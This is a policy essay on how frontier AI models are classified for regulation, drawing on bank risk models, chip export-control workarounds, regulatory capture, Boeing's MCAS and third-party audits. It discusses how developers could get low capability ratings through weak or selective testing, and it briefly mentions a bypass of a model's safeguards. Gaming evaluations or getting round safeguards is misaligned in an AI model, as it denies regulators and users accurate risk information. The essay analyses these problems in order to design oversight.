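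Banks' estimates of default risk for the same company in the same year were 22 to 29 per cent lower when the estimates counted towards capital requirements. That cut the required capital by about 12.5 to 17.5 per cent. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the loans under the new system, an increase of 76 per cent.

The banks seem to have known that these loans were riskier than their estimates implied, because the interest rates they charged were similar to or higher than those on the other loans. For the same borrower, banks that were short of capital, and so had the most to gain, also gave the lowest estimates. Behn and colleagues acknowledge that other explanations are possible, and their data cover one country up to 2012. But comparing loans to the same company rules out the simplest alternative, that the new system happened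 to cover safer borrowers.

In 2010 the banks' models underestimated defaults by about one percentage point more on loans made in the year after the reform than on loans made in the year before. Banks showed no sign of cutting their estimates for existing loans when those loans moved to the new system. The larger error on new loans could have arisen without any false figures, because bank staff know things about borrowers that do not appear in the accounts, and they may have had less reason to include bad news once it raised the bank's costs.

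AI developers have similar discretion. They choose the tests, decide how hard to try to draw out the model's capabilities, and interpret the results, so weak or selective testing could produce a low rating without the developer saying anything false. The German case also suggests that approving a developer's methods in advance would not solve the problem, because supervisors had approved the banks' models. Comparing the banks revealed the pattern. The equivalent for AI would be a second evaluator who tests the same model and gains nothing from a low score.

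### Staying just below a threshold

A company can also avoid stricter rules by changing what it does and reporting it accurately. In France, a firm with 50 or more employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff and meet several other requirements. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) examined tax records from 1995 to 2007, with about 200,000 manufacturing firms in the main analysis, and found a bulge of firms just below the threshold and a sharp drop between 49 and 50 employees.

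They estimated from the shape of the distribution that the rules cost firms above the threshold as much as a 2.3 per cent tax on labour would. Workers lost the most, and large firms lost too. Small firms gained because they were exempt from the rules and weaker demand for labour held down the wages they paid.

Chipmakers have done something similar. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of chips that met two conditions. One was a processing score of at least 4,800, which multiplies the chip's speed (in trillions of operations per second) by the number of bits in each operation. The other was a connection to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 met both:

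312 × 16 = 4,992, with a connection of 600 gigabytes per second

Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing score but a connection of only 400 gigabytes per second. It later made the H800 from its faster H100 in a similar way. Both chips were legal and still very useful for training AI. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. In October 2023 the US government dropped the connection test, which brought both chips under the restrictions, and Nvidia designed a slower chip, the H20, to fit the new limits.

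Nvidia could easily escape the 2022 rule because a chip had to meet both conditions to be covered, and Nvidia could fail one of them without giving up much. The US framework for AI models reportedly has a similar weakness because it exempts open-weight models. A developer could avoid a review by publishing its model's parameters, though few companies would give away a valuable product for that reason alone.

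A bulge of AI models just below a compute threshold would be hard to spot from outside. Given the typical error in Epoch AI's estimates, a model that it put at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could easily have used 4 × 10^24 or 2 × 10^25. A low figure also reveals little about motive. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

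That is a third of the EU's threshold, but DeepSeek had a good reason to use less compute regardless of the EU's rules, because it could not freely buy the best chips.

Capability ratings are just as hard to interpret. For example, METR disagreed with Anthropic over automated research, but the evidence was uncertain, so the disagreement does not show that Anthropic chose the lower rating for its own benefit. The Commission is better placed to look for a pattern because it can demand compute figures and test results from many providers and compare them.

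### Why a company might want a high rating

A model's hacking ability comes largely from its skill at reading and writing code, which many customers also pay for. A developer that warns about this ability therefore also advertises the model. When Anthropic told investors in November that it had met its research threshold, that was good news for them, but a safety reviewer would see the same rapid progress as a reason for concern.

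A high rating can also justify restricting a model to selected customers, who may pay more for a model their competitors cannot get. It gives the company a reason to talk to security officials, who may become customers or help write the rules. A regulator has little reason to investigate a rating that seems too cautious.

In return for these benefits, the company has to pay for safeguards and may lose sales. These costs are sometimes small. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, each still released the model that received a precautionary high rating in 2025. A high rating is stronger evidence of real danger when the company gives up something valuable because of it, which is why people argued about what Anthropic was really giving up when it withheld Claude Mythos.

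### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave access to a group of launch partners that included Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic wanted defenders to be able to fix weaknesses before attackers had a similar tool.

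Anthropic wrote in the system card that it restricted Mythos because of the model's large increase in capabilities. The restriction did not result from a formal rating. A comment on the forum post *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* quotes the company as writing that the decision "does not stem from" the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which has no threshold for cyberattacks. Outsiders therefore had no published criterion for checking the decision and no way to tell when the restriction should end.

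OpenAI set a well-known precedent in 2019 when it at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, over fears of misuse. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, wrote that GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, though he thought the caution reasonable at the time. He considered Mythos different because the danger was specific. Anyone with a credit card could have used it to find unknown flaws in almost all the world's software.

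#### The sceptics' case

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, tested whether cheaper models could find the same flaws. All eight models spotted a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had showcased, including one that used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens. Only one of the eight fully worked out the subtler OpenBSD flaw. Fort concluded that the advantage lies in the whole system that searches, checks and repairs code, not in any one model.

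Fort's test was much easier than Anthropic's because he gave the models the faulty section of code with some context, whereas Mythos had to search for the flaw. Most of his models also raised false alarms. When he showed six of them the repaired FreeBSD code three times each, only one recognised every time that it was safe. Fort wrote that his experiments did not show that open models could find and exploit the flaw by themselves. He also had a commercial interest in the answer, since AISLE sells a rival product.

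In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, Marcus added that one demonstration was easier than a real attack because a security feature called sandboxing was off, and he saw the model as an incremental improvement on its predecessors. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, expected Mythos to find a long list of flaws in it but got a single minor one. He called the publicity "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". But curl is among the most heavily checked programs in the world, and other AI tools had already removed its easier flaws.

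The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* cites a Financial Times report, based on several unnamed sources, that Anthropic was holding Mythos back until it had enough computing capacity to serve customers. If so, Anthropic gave up few sales by restricting the model, and the restriction is weaker evidence of danger than it appeared. But a company can be both short of chips and worried about hackers, so the report does not show that the danger was invented.

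#### The evidence that the capability was real

The best evidence came from outside Anthropic. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model solved 73 per cent of expert-level hacking challenges. No model could solve challenges at that level before April 2025. Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a corporate network. Across its attempts it averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-protected one.

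Mozilla fixed 271 Firefox vulnerabilities that Mythos had found, according to Schneier's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). An earlier search with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes. The two searches were not a controlled comparison, so some of the difference may reflect greater effort in the later search. Mozilla also said that an elite human researcher could have found every flaw it had seen, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. That hardly makes the flaws less dangerous, since few attackers can hire a team of elite researchers.

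*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a security tester, distinguishes general hacking from the narrower skill of finding unknown flaws and building attacks that exploit them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was cheaper and already on sale to the public, did about as well as Mythos on general tests. Mythos was far ahead on the narrower skill. In a test based on 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, Mythos took full control in 16 to 18 cases and GPT-5.5 in one or two.

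The test set-up could still change the answer. The essay describes an experiment by the company Semgrep in which Opus 4.6 and other models failed to identify the OpenBSD flaw, even with access to the right file. The Decoder reports that when another company, Vidoc, ran Opus 4.6 with different software, the model found the flaw in all three attempts. A critic and a supporter of the restriction could therefore each cite one of these results.

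Overall, the evidence supports a restricted release in April. Mythos was much better at building working attacks, and even a short head start gave defenders time to repair software that millions of people use. The case for treating Mythos as unique was weaker and did not last. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that both Mythos and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded the trend the UK institute estimated in February.

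#### What Anthropic gained and lost

Anthropic promised partners up to $100 million in free use of Mythos. After that, they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, which Fort put at several times the price of Opus 4.6. The company was discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 2 June, and the company was admitting about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. In October it turned the arrangement into a programme with three levels of access for security professionals.

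In the same June announcement, Anthropic said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to release these abilities to everyone. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public, but Fable did not offer everything Mythos could do. *Behold Mythos!*, on the education site DeepLearning.AI, explains that Fable passed some requests to a less powerful model and told the user. A sceptic could take the release as a sign that Anthropic had acquired enough chips, but it is also consistent with the company's stated reason, since Anthropic had found a way to sell the model while blocking much of its hacking ability.

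Three days after that, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order concerned a way around Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic's warnings may not have caused it. But a company that tells officials its model could endanger national security gives them a reason to intervene, and it cannot control what they do next. This risk makes exaggeration less attractive than it would be if a high rating brought only publicity.

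### Who gains when the tier changes for everyone

Developers also care where the line falls for other companies, and they can lobby for a wider or narrower tier. A fixed cost of €40 million is 0.4 per cent of turnover for a firm with a turnover of €10 billion, but 40 per cent for one with €100 million. A large company may therefore welcome a rule that raises its own costs if the rule hurts smaller rivals more. The German banking reform also favoured large firms. Only the largest banks could afford to build approved models, and they increased their lending by about 9 per cent relative to banks that stayed with the old system.

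The French rules worked the other way because they exempted small firms. Which companies gain from a stricter tier depends on who has to join it:

| Change | Developers likely to gain | Developers likely to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the compute threshold | The largest, which already run similar tests | Smaller firms that enter the tier |
| Raise the compute threshold | Firms that leave the tier, such as Mistral if the EU moved to 10^26 FLOP | Firms still in the tier, whose rivals' costs fall |
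| Exempt firms with low revenue | Start-ups | Established companies |
| Include open-weight models | Developers of closed models | Developers of open models |
| Require safeguards that some firms already use | Firms that have paid for them | Firms that have not |

The last row describes Anthropic's position fairly well, since the company spends heavily on safeguards and recommends stricter measures for the whole industry. Self-interest could explain that recommendation, but so could a sincere wish for more caution, because a company that slowed down alone would mostly help less careful rivals.

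A regulator can learn more from the details of the rules a company supports. A leading developer that backs strict duties for the most capable models, including its own, accepts costs that smaller competitors avoid. If it also wants those duties to cover much weaker models, the regulator should ask for evidence that those models are dangerous. A smaller developer that wants a higher threshold should likewise have to show that the models that would leave the tier are safe, not just that compliance is expensive.

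## Can whoever classifies be captured?

A regulator that asks companies for evidence may still come to judge it in their favour. Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve a particular interest rather than its public purpose. Taking the power to classify models away from developers would achieve little if they, or anyone else with a stake in the result, could steer whoever received it.

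### From Stigler to a stricter test

The best-known account of capture is the economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). It argues that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Stigler thought industries wanted four things from the state: subsidies, barriers to new competitors, help against substitute products, and fixed prices. Barriers could be worth more than subsidies, because a subsidy attracts new competitors who share it.

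One of his examples concerned thresholds. In the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks, which were taking freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. For four-wheel trucks in 48 states, Stigler estimated:

weight limit = 12.28 + 0.0336 × farm trucks + 0.0287 × rail haul + 0.264 × good roads

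The weight limit is in thousands of pounds, farm trucks are counted per 1,000 farm workers, the average rail haul is in miles, and good roads are given as a percentage of state highways. An extra 100 miles of average rail haul was associated with a limit about 2,900 pounds higher. Trucks competed mainly over short distances, so railways with long hauls had less reason to oppose them. But better roads were also associated with higher limits, and protecting weak roads from heavy trucks is a sound public reason for a limit, so we can't tell from the equation what legislators were trying to do.

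Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture". A retrospective in the online magazine ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first weakness of Stigler's article.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object to inferring capture merely because an industry benefits. They would require anyone who alleges it to do three things: define the public interest in a way that others can dispute, show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's, and show that the industry deliberately caused a good part of the shift, not just that it had a motive to. Scholars have often quoted an 1892 letter in which a corporate lawyer, Richard Olney, told a railway president that the new railway commission would come to see things the railways' way. Carpenter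 and Moss reply that the letter proves only that Olney expected this to happen.

Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Capture is "weak" if the industry makes regulation worse but the public is still better off than with none, and "strong" if the public would be better off abolishing or replacing the regulation. Stigler worried mostly about rules that keep competitors out, but an industry can also weaken rules that protect the public, which Carpenter and Moss call "corrosive" capture.

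The first requirement, identifying the public interest, is the hardest to meet. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests looking for it in the laws a legislature has passed. This works fairly well in the EU, where the AI Act reserves the upper tier for models that match the most advanced ones. It works badly for the US federal framework, which rests on an executive order and reportedly leaves its main terms undefined.

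The test suits accusations of capture, and Carpenter and Moss accept that it will miss some real cases. A legislature designing a new body to classify AI models can guard against capture without first proving that it has happened.

### Whose interest?

Developers are only one of the groups that might want to influence a tier, and each would leave different evidence:

| Interest served | What might happen | Evidence that would show it |
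|---|---|---|
| Developers | Officials raise a threshold, add an exemption or accept weak tests | A company sought the change, the officials' own experts opposed it, and records link the decision to the company's pressure |
| Security agencies or politicians | Officials treat a company's models harshly or leniently for reasons unrelated to risk | Models with similar test results get different treatment, which follows each company's relations with the government |
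| Clients who pay an assessor | The assessor reports what the client wants to hear | A second assessor with nothing to gain gets worse results, and reported scores cluster just inside the limit |

Security agencies have expertise that few civilian bodies have, but they also have their own interests. The NSA defends American networks and breaks into foreign ones, so it may want early use of a model that is good at hacking, and may not want everyone else to have it. Outsiders cannot check for bias by comparing models, because the US government keeps its benchmark secret and did not publish its reasons for the export-control action against Anthropic.

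A minister who openly chooses a stricter tier than the experts recommend is not captured. The danger is that ministers will distort the factual findings to support their choice, or discourage experts from reporting them, as Nutt's dismissal could have done.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that AI threatens the income of many established groups, including lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies, and that any of them could try to sway a central regulator. A medical association might ask the regulator to put every model that gives health advice in the top tier. It could cite patient safety whether or not it also wanted to protect its members' fees, so the regulator would need evidence of harm to patients.

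### Lobbying over where the line falls

The most detailed study of how AI companies influence American policy, Wei, Ezell and colleagues' *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), relies on 17 interviews conducted in January and February of that year. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with researchers, six with American think tanks, advocacy groups or funders, and four with European or British policy organisations. The team did not approach anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models.

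They showed each interviewee a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most. Interviewees named these most often:

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, such as steering debate towards some risks and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence on academics, for instance through funding and computing power | 10 |
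| Managing information, such as withholding details of a model | 9 |
| Status, or officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |

These numbers show how many interviews raised each channel, not how much it changed policy, and the list may have prompted some answers. The sample is also small and leaves out the companies' side. Still, most interviewees did not think American AI policy was already captured, which makes the study more credible than if it had only confirmed its critics' fears. Most worried about rules that were too weak, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, which is closer to corrosive capture than to Stigler's barriers to entry.

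Agenda-setting matters particularly for classification. Interviewees feared that when companies publish their own safety policies, they "essentially set[] the agenda for regulation". California's law later required large developers to define their own catastrophic-risk thresholds, much as leading companies already did. A former congressional staffer said companies also move the argument into technical details where officials cannot match their data. This tactic would work well in a dispute about whether a benchmark should count.

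#### Brussels

An interviewee told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to weaken the AI Act by raising its compute threshold and widening its open-source exemption. Two others mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who became a co-founder of Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company. This meets part of Carpenter and Moss's test, because a company acted on a clear interest. But Epoch AI estimates that two of Mistral's later models exceed the threshold legislators adopted, so the lobbying appears to have failed on this point.

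Pressure to loosen the rules has continued. In October 2026, a group of entrepreneurs and scientists urged EU leaders to choose "simplification over suffocation" in an open letter, The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026). A general appeal like this is ordinary politics. If the Commission did raise the threshold, the useful evidence about capture would be whether it had followed its own technical assessment of the models that would leave the tier.

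#### The states and Washington

California's first attempt to regulate frontier models, Senate Bill 1047, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. This is a respectable criticism of compute thresholds, and many researchers share it, but it supports covering more models, and the veto left all of them uncovered.

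New York's change to its definition of a large developer had clearer beneficiaries. Suppose a start-up spends $200 million on computing power to train a frontier model before it earns much revenue. The original version would have classified it as a large developer, but the amended law does not, because it counts revenue instead. The governor also had a public reason for the change, since it matched California's rule and spared companies from applying two definitions.

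Developers and investors have since spent money on the dispute more openly. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new political group, Leading the Future, which started with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's law. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports stronger rules. Developers therefore do not form a single lobby, which makes it harder for any one of them to capture a legislature.

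The companies that commented on the draft US federal framework may have improved it with their expertise. Checking whether they also shifted the threshold for high-capability models in their own favour would require comparing the draft, their comments and the final text, all of which remain unpublished. Publishing companies' proposed changes to tier definitions would make this comparison routine without revealing any test questions.

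### Depending on the developer

A regulator can come to favour developers even without lobbying, because it needs their help to do its job. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) identifies three conditions that make capture more likely: rapid innovation, companies that know much more than their regulators, and resources concentrated in a few firms. Frontier AI has all three. Officials who know they lack expertise ask the people who have it, many of whom work for the companies being regulated.

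The European Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times figure of about 40 for the AI Office's safety unit in September. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (ABC News, 2026) describes an expansion of the office by 38 people, who may be largely the same team. The Centre for the Governance of AI forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028, which would give 36 people roughly three to nine models each.

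AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reports that eight think tanks have asked the Commission for 160 staff by 2030. The present team can still act quickly. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the team sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. But a small team has to choose which answers to check, and will find it easier to accept a company's analysis than to repeat it.

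Britain started its AI Security Institute in 2023 with £100 million, and by 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. It has far more testers than the EU's unit, although it advises on models and does not put them in legal tiers. For 2024, Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American equivalent, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Regulators also depend on the industry for staff. Developers pay much more than governments, and people who understand frontier models have usually worked for a developer or could easily do so. One person interviewed by Wei and colleagues compared this with nuclear energy in the 1950s, when there were also few credible experts outside the industry. Banning everyone with industry experience would leave regulators unable to judge the evidence. A waiting period before officials can join a company whose models they have classified would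 do less damage, particularly if the government paid them during it.

Closer access has a similar drawback. Martino Lena mentions a Hungarian proposal to put EU safety teams inside developers' offices. The teams would see far more there than from Brussels, but they might start to think like the developers. In 2009 an internal review of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which keeps supervisors inside large banks, found that its staff were too deferential to the banks. Regulators can limit this risk by rotating teams and having colleagues who work elsewhere make the final decision.

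The EU has also tried to balance the outside advice it receives. Uuk reported that in November, members of the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and other groups, elected one co-chair for commercial interests and one for non-commercial interests. Having a co-chair from each side helps only if the non-commercial members can afford to do technical work comparable to that of the commercial members. Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding for that purpose.

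### When Boeing's employees acted for the regulator

Aviation shows how far a regulator can come to depend on a manufacturer. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that a new airliner is safe, but it has long let manufacturers' employees do some of that work. Until 2009, the FAA individually appointed the Boeing employees who did it, and they dealt directly with FAA engineers. Boeing then began to choose them, and they reported to Boeing managers. By the time Boeing's 737 MAX was in service, a little over 40 FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees doing this work.

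The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. During testing in 2016, Boeing increased how far the software could move the horizontal part of the tail, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees per activation, but important FAA officials did not learn of the change. The FAA agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual and certified the aircraft in March 2017. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

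Part of the failure was that Boeing did not classify MCAS as a safety-critical system, which would have brought closer scrutiny from the FAA. Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within about four seconds, but in a 2012 simulator test one of its own pilots had taken more than ten seconds and found the result catastrophic. Investigators for the House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that some of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew of this result, but that Boeing had not told the agency.

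The committee also cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of employees who replied had perceived undue pressure. In two cases, one of them involving the MAX's rudder cables, FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own technical experts. This is the strongest evidence of capture in the story. The missing information about MCAS suggests deception, which a company can practise on a regulator it has not captured. In January 2021 Boeing admitted in a settlement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had misled the FAA group that decided what training MAX pilots needed.

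Congress changed the system in December 2020 but kept delegation. The FAA must now approve the employees a manufacturer selects, and those employees can speak directly to FAA advisers. Managers who put improper pressure on these employees face civil penalties. Manufacturers must disclose critical information about systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command, and the FAA must review the most important new design features before it delegates work on them. In 2024, an expert panel required by the law reported that Boeing's reorganised unit gave managers fewer opportunities to retaliate, though they could still do so through decisions about pay and layoffs.

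AI regulators already rely on tests run by developers' employees, whom the regulators neither chose nor approved. The MCAS case supports requiring developers to report any change that makes an earlier test out of date, such as new tools that make a model better at hacking. It also supports giving the employees who run the tests a protected route to the regulator. The European Commission has opened a confidential whistleblowing channel, but a worker who uses it has to decide to report a problem against the employer's wishes. Routine conversations between testers and officials would reveal problems earlier and at less risk to the testers.

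### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Outside assessors could avoid pressure from a developer's managers, but an assessor the developer hires still depends on it for the next contract. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy for this dependence in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, 2013). Since 1996, a court order had required factories with high pollution potential to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year and reported to the state regulator. Factories, auditors and the regulator all agreed the reports were unreliable.

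The experiment covered 473 factories, mostly textile plants, in 2009 and 2010. Of these, 240 chosen at random kept hiring their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent institutions repeated the measurements after a random fifth of the visits. In the second year, the researchers also paid more to auditors whose figures were more accurate.

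J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* reports that factories under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost about 40,000 to do properly. Many auditors apparently skipped some tests. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the legal limit for soot and other airborne particles, when the true figure was 59 per cent. In their reports, 73 per cent of readings were just below the limit, compared with 19 per cent in the repeat measurements.

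The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, from 29 per cent of readings to about 6. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more accurately under the new one, so the improvement did not come from choosing more honest auditors. Factories also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts because they were the most likely to face closure. According to 3ie, which funded the study, the regulator then began to change its rules to make auditors independent.

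Duflo and colleagues also tested extra government inspections, which raised the number of visits from 1.4 to 3.1 a year. Inspectors caught more violations, but the regulator imposed hardly any more of its costly penalties, and the fall in pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Similarly, hiring more evaluators in the EU will change developers' behaviour only if the Commission acts on what they find.

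#### How far the lesson carries over

The results show that auditors respond to who chooses and pays them. But the factories got random assignment, central payment, a higher fee and repeat measurements together, so the results do not show which of these caused the improvement. A government that copied only the central fund could not count on the same benefit.

The factories were also small or medium-sized. Duflo and colleagues thought the reform would matter less for the largest plants, which had to use bigger, mostly non-profit auditors with more of a reputation to protect. The best-known evaluators of AI models are more like those auditors than like Gujarat's private firms. But they also depend on developers for access, so the authority would have to guarantee access as well as payment.

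Measurement was also easier in Gujarat, where the two teams could use the same standard methods, usually within days of each other, and a legal limit defined a violation. AI evaluators mostly lack such standards, so two of them can honestly disagree. Few organisations can run the hardest tests, and one that specialises in biology cannot simply take over a hacking evaluation. An authority could still assign evaluators at random within each speciality if each had at least two or three.

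Random checks are also weaker when there are few models. An audit team with the maximum of 15 factories made 45 visits a year. If it always lied and each visit had a one-in-five chance of a check, its chance of escaping every check was tiny:

0.8^45 ≈ 0.00004

An AI evaluator that assessed only five models a year would escape about a third of the time:

0.8^5 ≈ 0.33

For the few models near the top tier, a regulator should therefore have a second team repeat the decisive tests every time.

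## Who would each of the main proposals put in charge?

Most published plans for classifying AI models would have an outsider check the developer's work. They differ over who that should be and whether the outsider could overrule the developer or only publish a different opinion. The leading developers now have plans of their own. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the positions of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and found "a variety of proposals without clear rules".

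### Compute first, then tests

Heim and Koessler's proposal to filter models by compute and then test them is mainly about what triggers stricter obligations. It would work with government or private testers.

Compute is a useful filter only while it predicts ability. Caputo (2025) explains that when developers improved their models mainly through larger initial training runs, a regulator could track the resources used in those runs and roughly predict what the next model could do. Caputo saw growing evidence that this period was ending. The thresholds also leave out the compute a model uses while it works on a task.

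Counting it would hardly help. Suppose a dense model with 100 billion parameters processes 100 million tokens while attacking a network, at two operations per parameter for each token:

2 × 10^11 × 10^8 = 2 × 10^19 FLOP

That is two millionths of the EU's threshold, yet the extra work may be the reason the attack succeeds.

Heim and Koessler can reply that they never meant compute to be the only measure. They also consider estimates of risk and "effective compute", which adjusts for better algorithms. A regulator could keep the compute filter and separately include small models that do unusually well on tests. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* similarly suggests that US officials could keep their hacking tests secret but publish a compute or capability screen, so that developers know whether to expect a review.

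### Regulating the developer instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large AI developers rather than particular models or uses. Legislators would decide which companies count as large, and a regulator could usually check this without testing any models. A company could not avoid the rules by training a model just below a compute threshold. The rules could also cover what staff do with a model before its release.

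But a small company can build a dangerous model too, for instance by fine-tuning an open one. Supporters can answer that the most capable models have come from companies with enormous budgets, though this answer weakens as the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls. The approach also still requires someone to decide which of a large developer's many models need strong protection against theft.

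In June, Anthropic (2026) published a framework for legislation that combined the two approaches. It would cover developers that trained models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a company that had raised billions but sold little, even though California does not count such a company as large. Anthropic adds that a capability threshold may make sense later, if dangerous models become cheaper to train.

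### Testing by the government

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would give the testing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to go through its evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but "not … approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings and its response, then make its own decision. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

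Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary that borrows OpenAI's title, objects that the plan depends on things that do not exist yet. OpenAI does not say where the threshold for testing should be or define "severe risk". There is no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI's contribution to its own development, and CAISI would work out the methods with the companies it measures. Because of the deadline, the strength of the requirement also depends on CAISI's staffing, so Congress could in effect cancel it by cutting CAISI's budget.

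OpenAI proposes building up CAISI first and making the tests compulsory afterwards. It also wants federal law to override state laws on the same risks once a federal framework is "in place". Khan warns that this could remove working state laws before the federal replacement is operating. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping the state laws in force until CAISI can run the tests.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants the government to judge safeguards as well as measure capabilities, and would hold developers' own safety frameworks to minimum federal standards (ARI, 2026). *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, ARI's paper, argues that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its commitments, with no external standard to stop it. Khan's point about missing measurements applies here too, since officials cannot easily set a minimum for something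 they cannot measure. They could start with hacking, where the tests are better.

The America First Policy Institute would have companies disclose models with state-of-the-art capabilities at any stage of development, so that disclosure covers models a developer's staff use before release.

### Separating the tester from the standard-setter

The most detailed proposal for changing the US federal system is the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, a memo by Mingyan Liu dated 9 October 2026. Liu objects that, under Executive Order 14409, the NSA helps write the classified benchmark and its director then decides which models meet it, though the order is ambiguous about the director's role. No independent expert can catch a mistake, so the NSA could delay a harmless model or let a dangerous one through without safeguards.

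The arrangement may also discourage developers from taking part, because they cannot see what the NSA tests or check that it treats companies equally. Since the scheme is voluntary, the government might never see the models that concern it most.

Liu would bring in federally funded research and development centres, which universities or nonprofits usually run with government money. The candidates are MITRE's national security centre, a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for income. The process would have five steps:

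1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA write the classified benchmark, in consultation with other officials.
2. A developer volunteers a model, and the Defense Department assigns it to a suitable centre.
3. The centre tests the model in an isolated computing environment and keeps full logs.
4. It sends the government a classified report on whether the model exceeds each threshold, does not exceed it, or is "undetermined".
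5. The NSA director uses the report to decide whether the model is covered.

The model for this is FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, in which independent assessors examine a service's security but agency officials decide whether to accept the risk. Liu decided against CAISI because its budget is very limited and the security agencies are unlikely to give classified work to a public-facing body.

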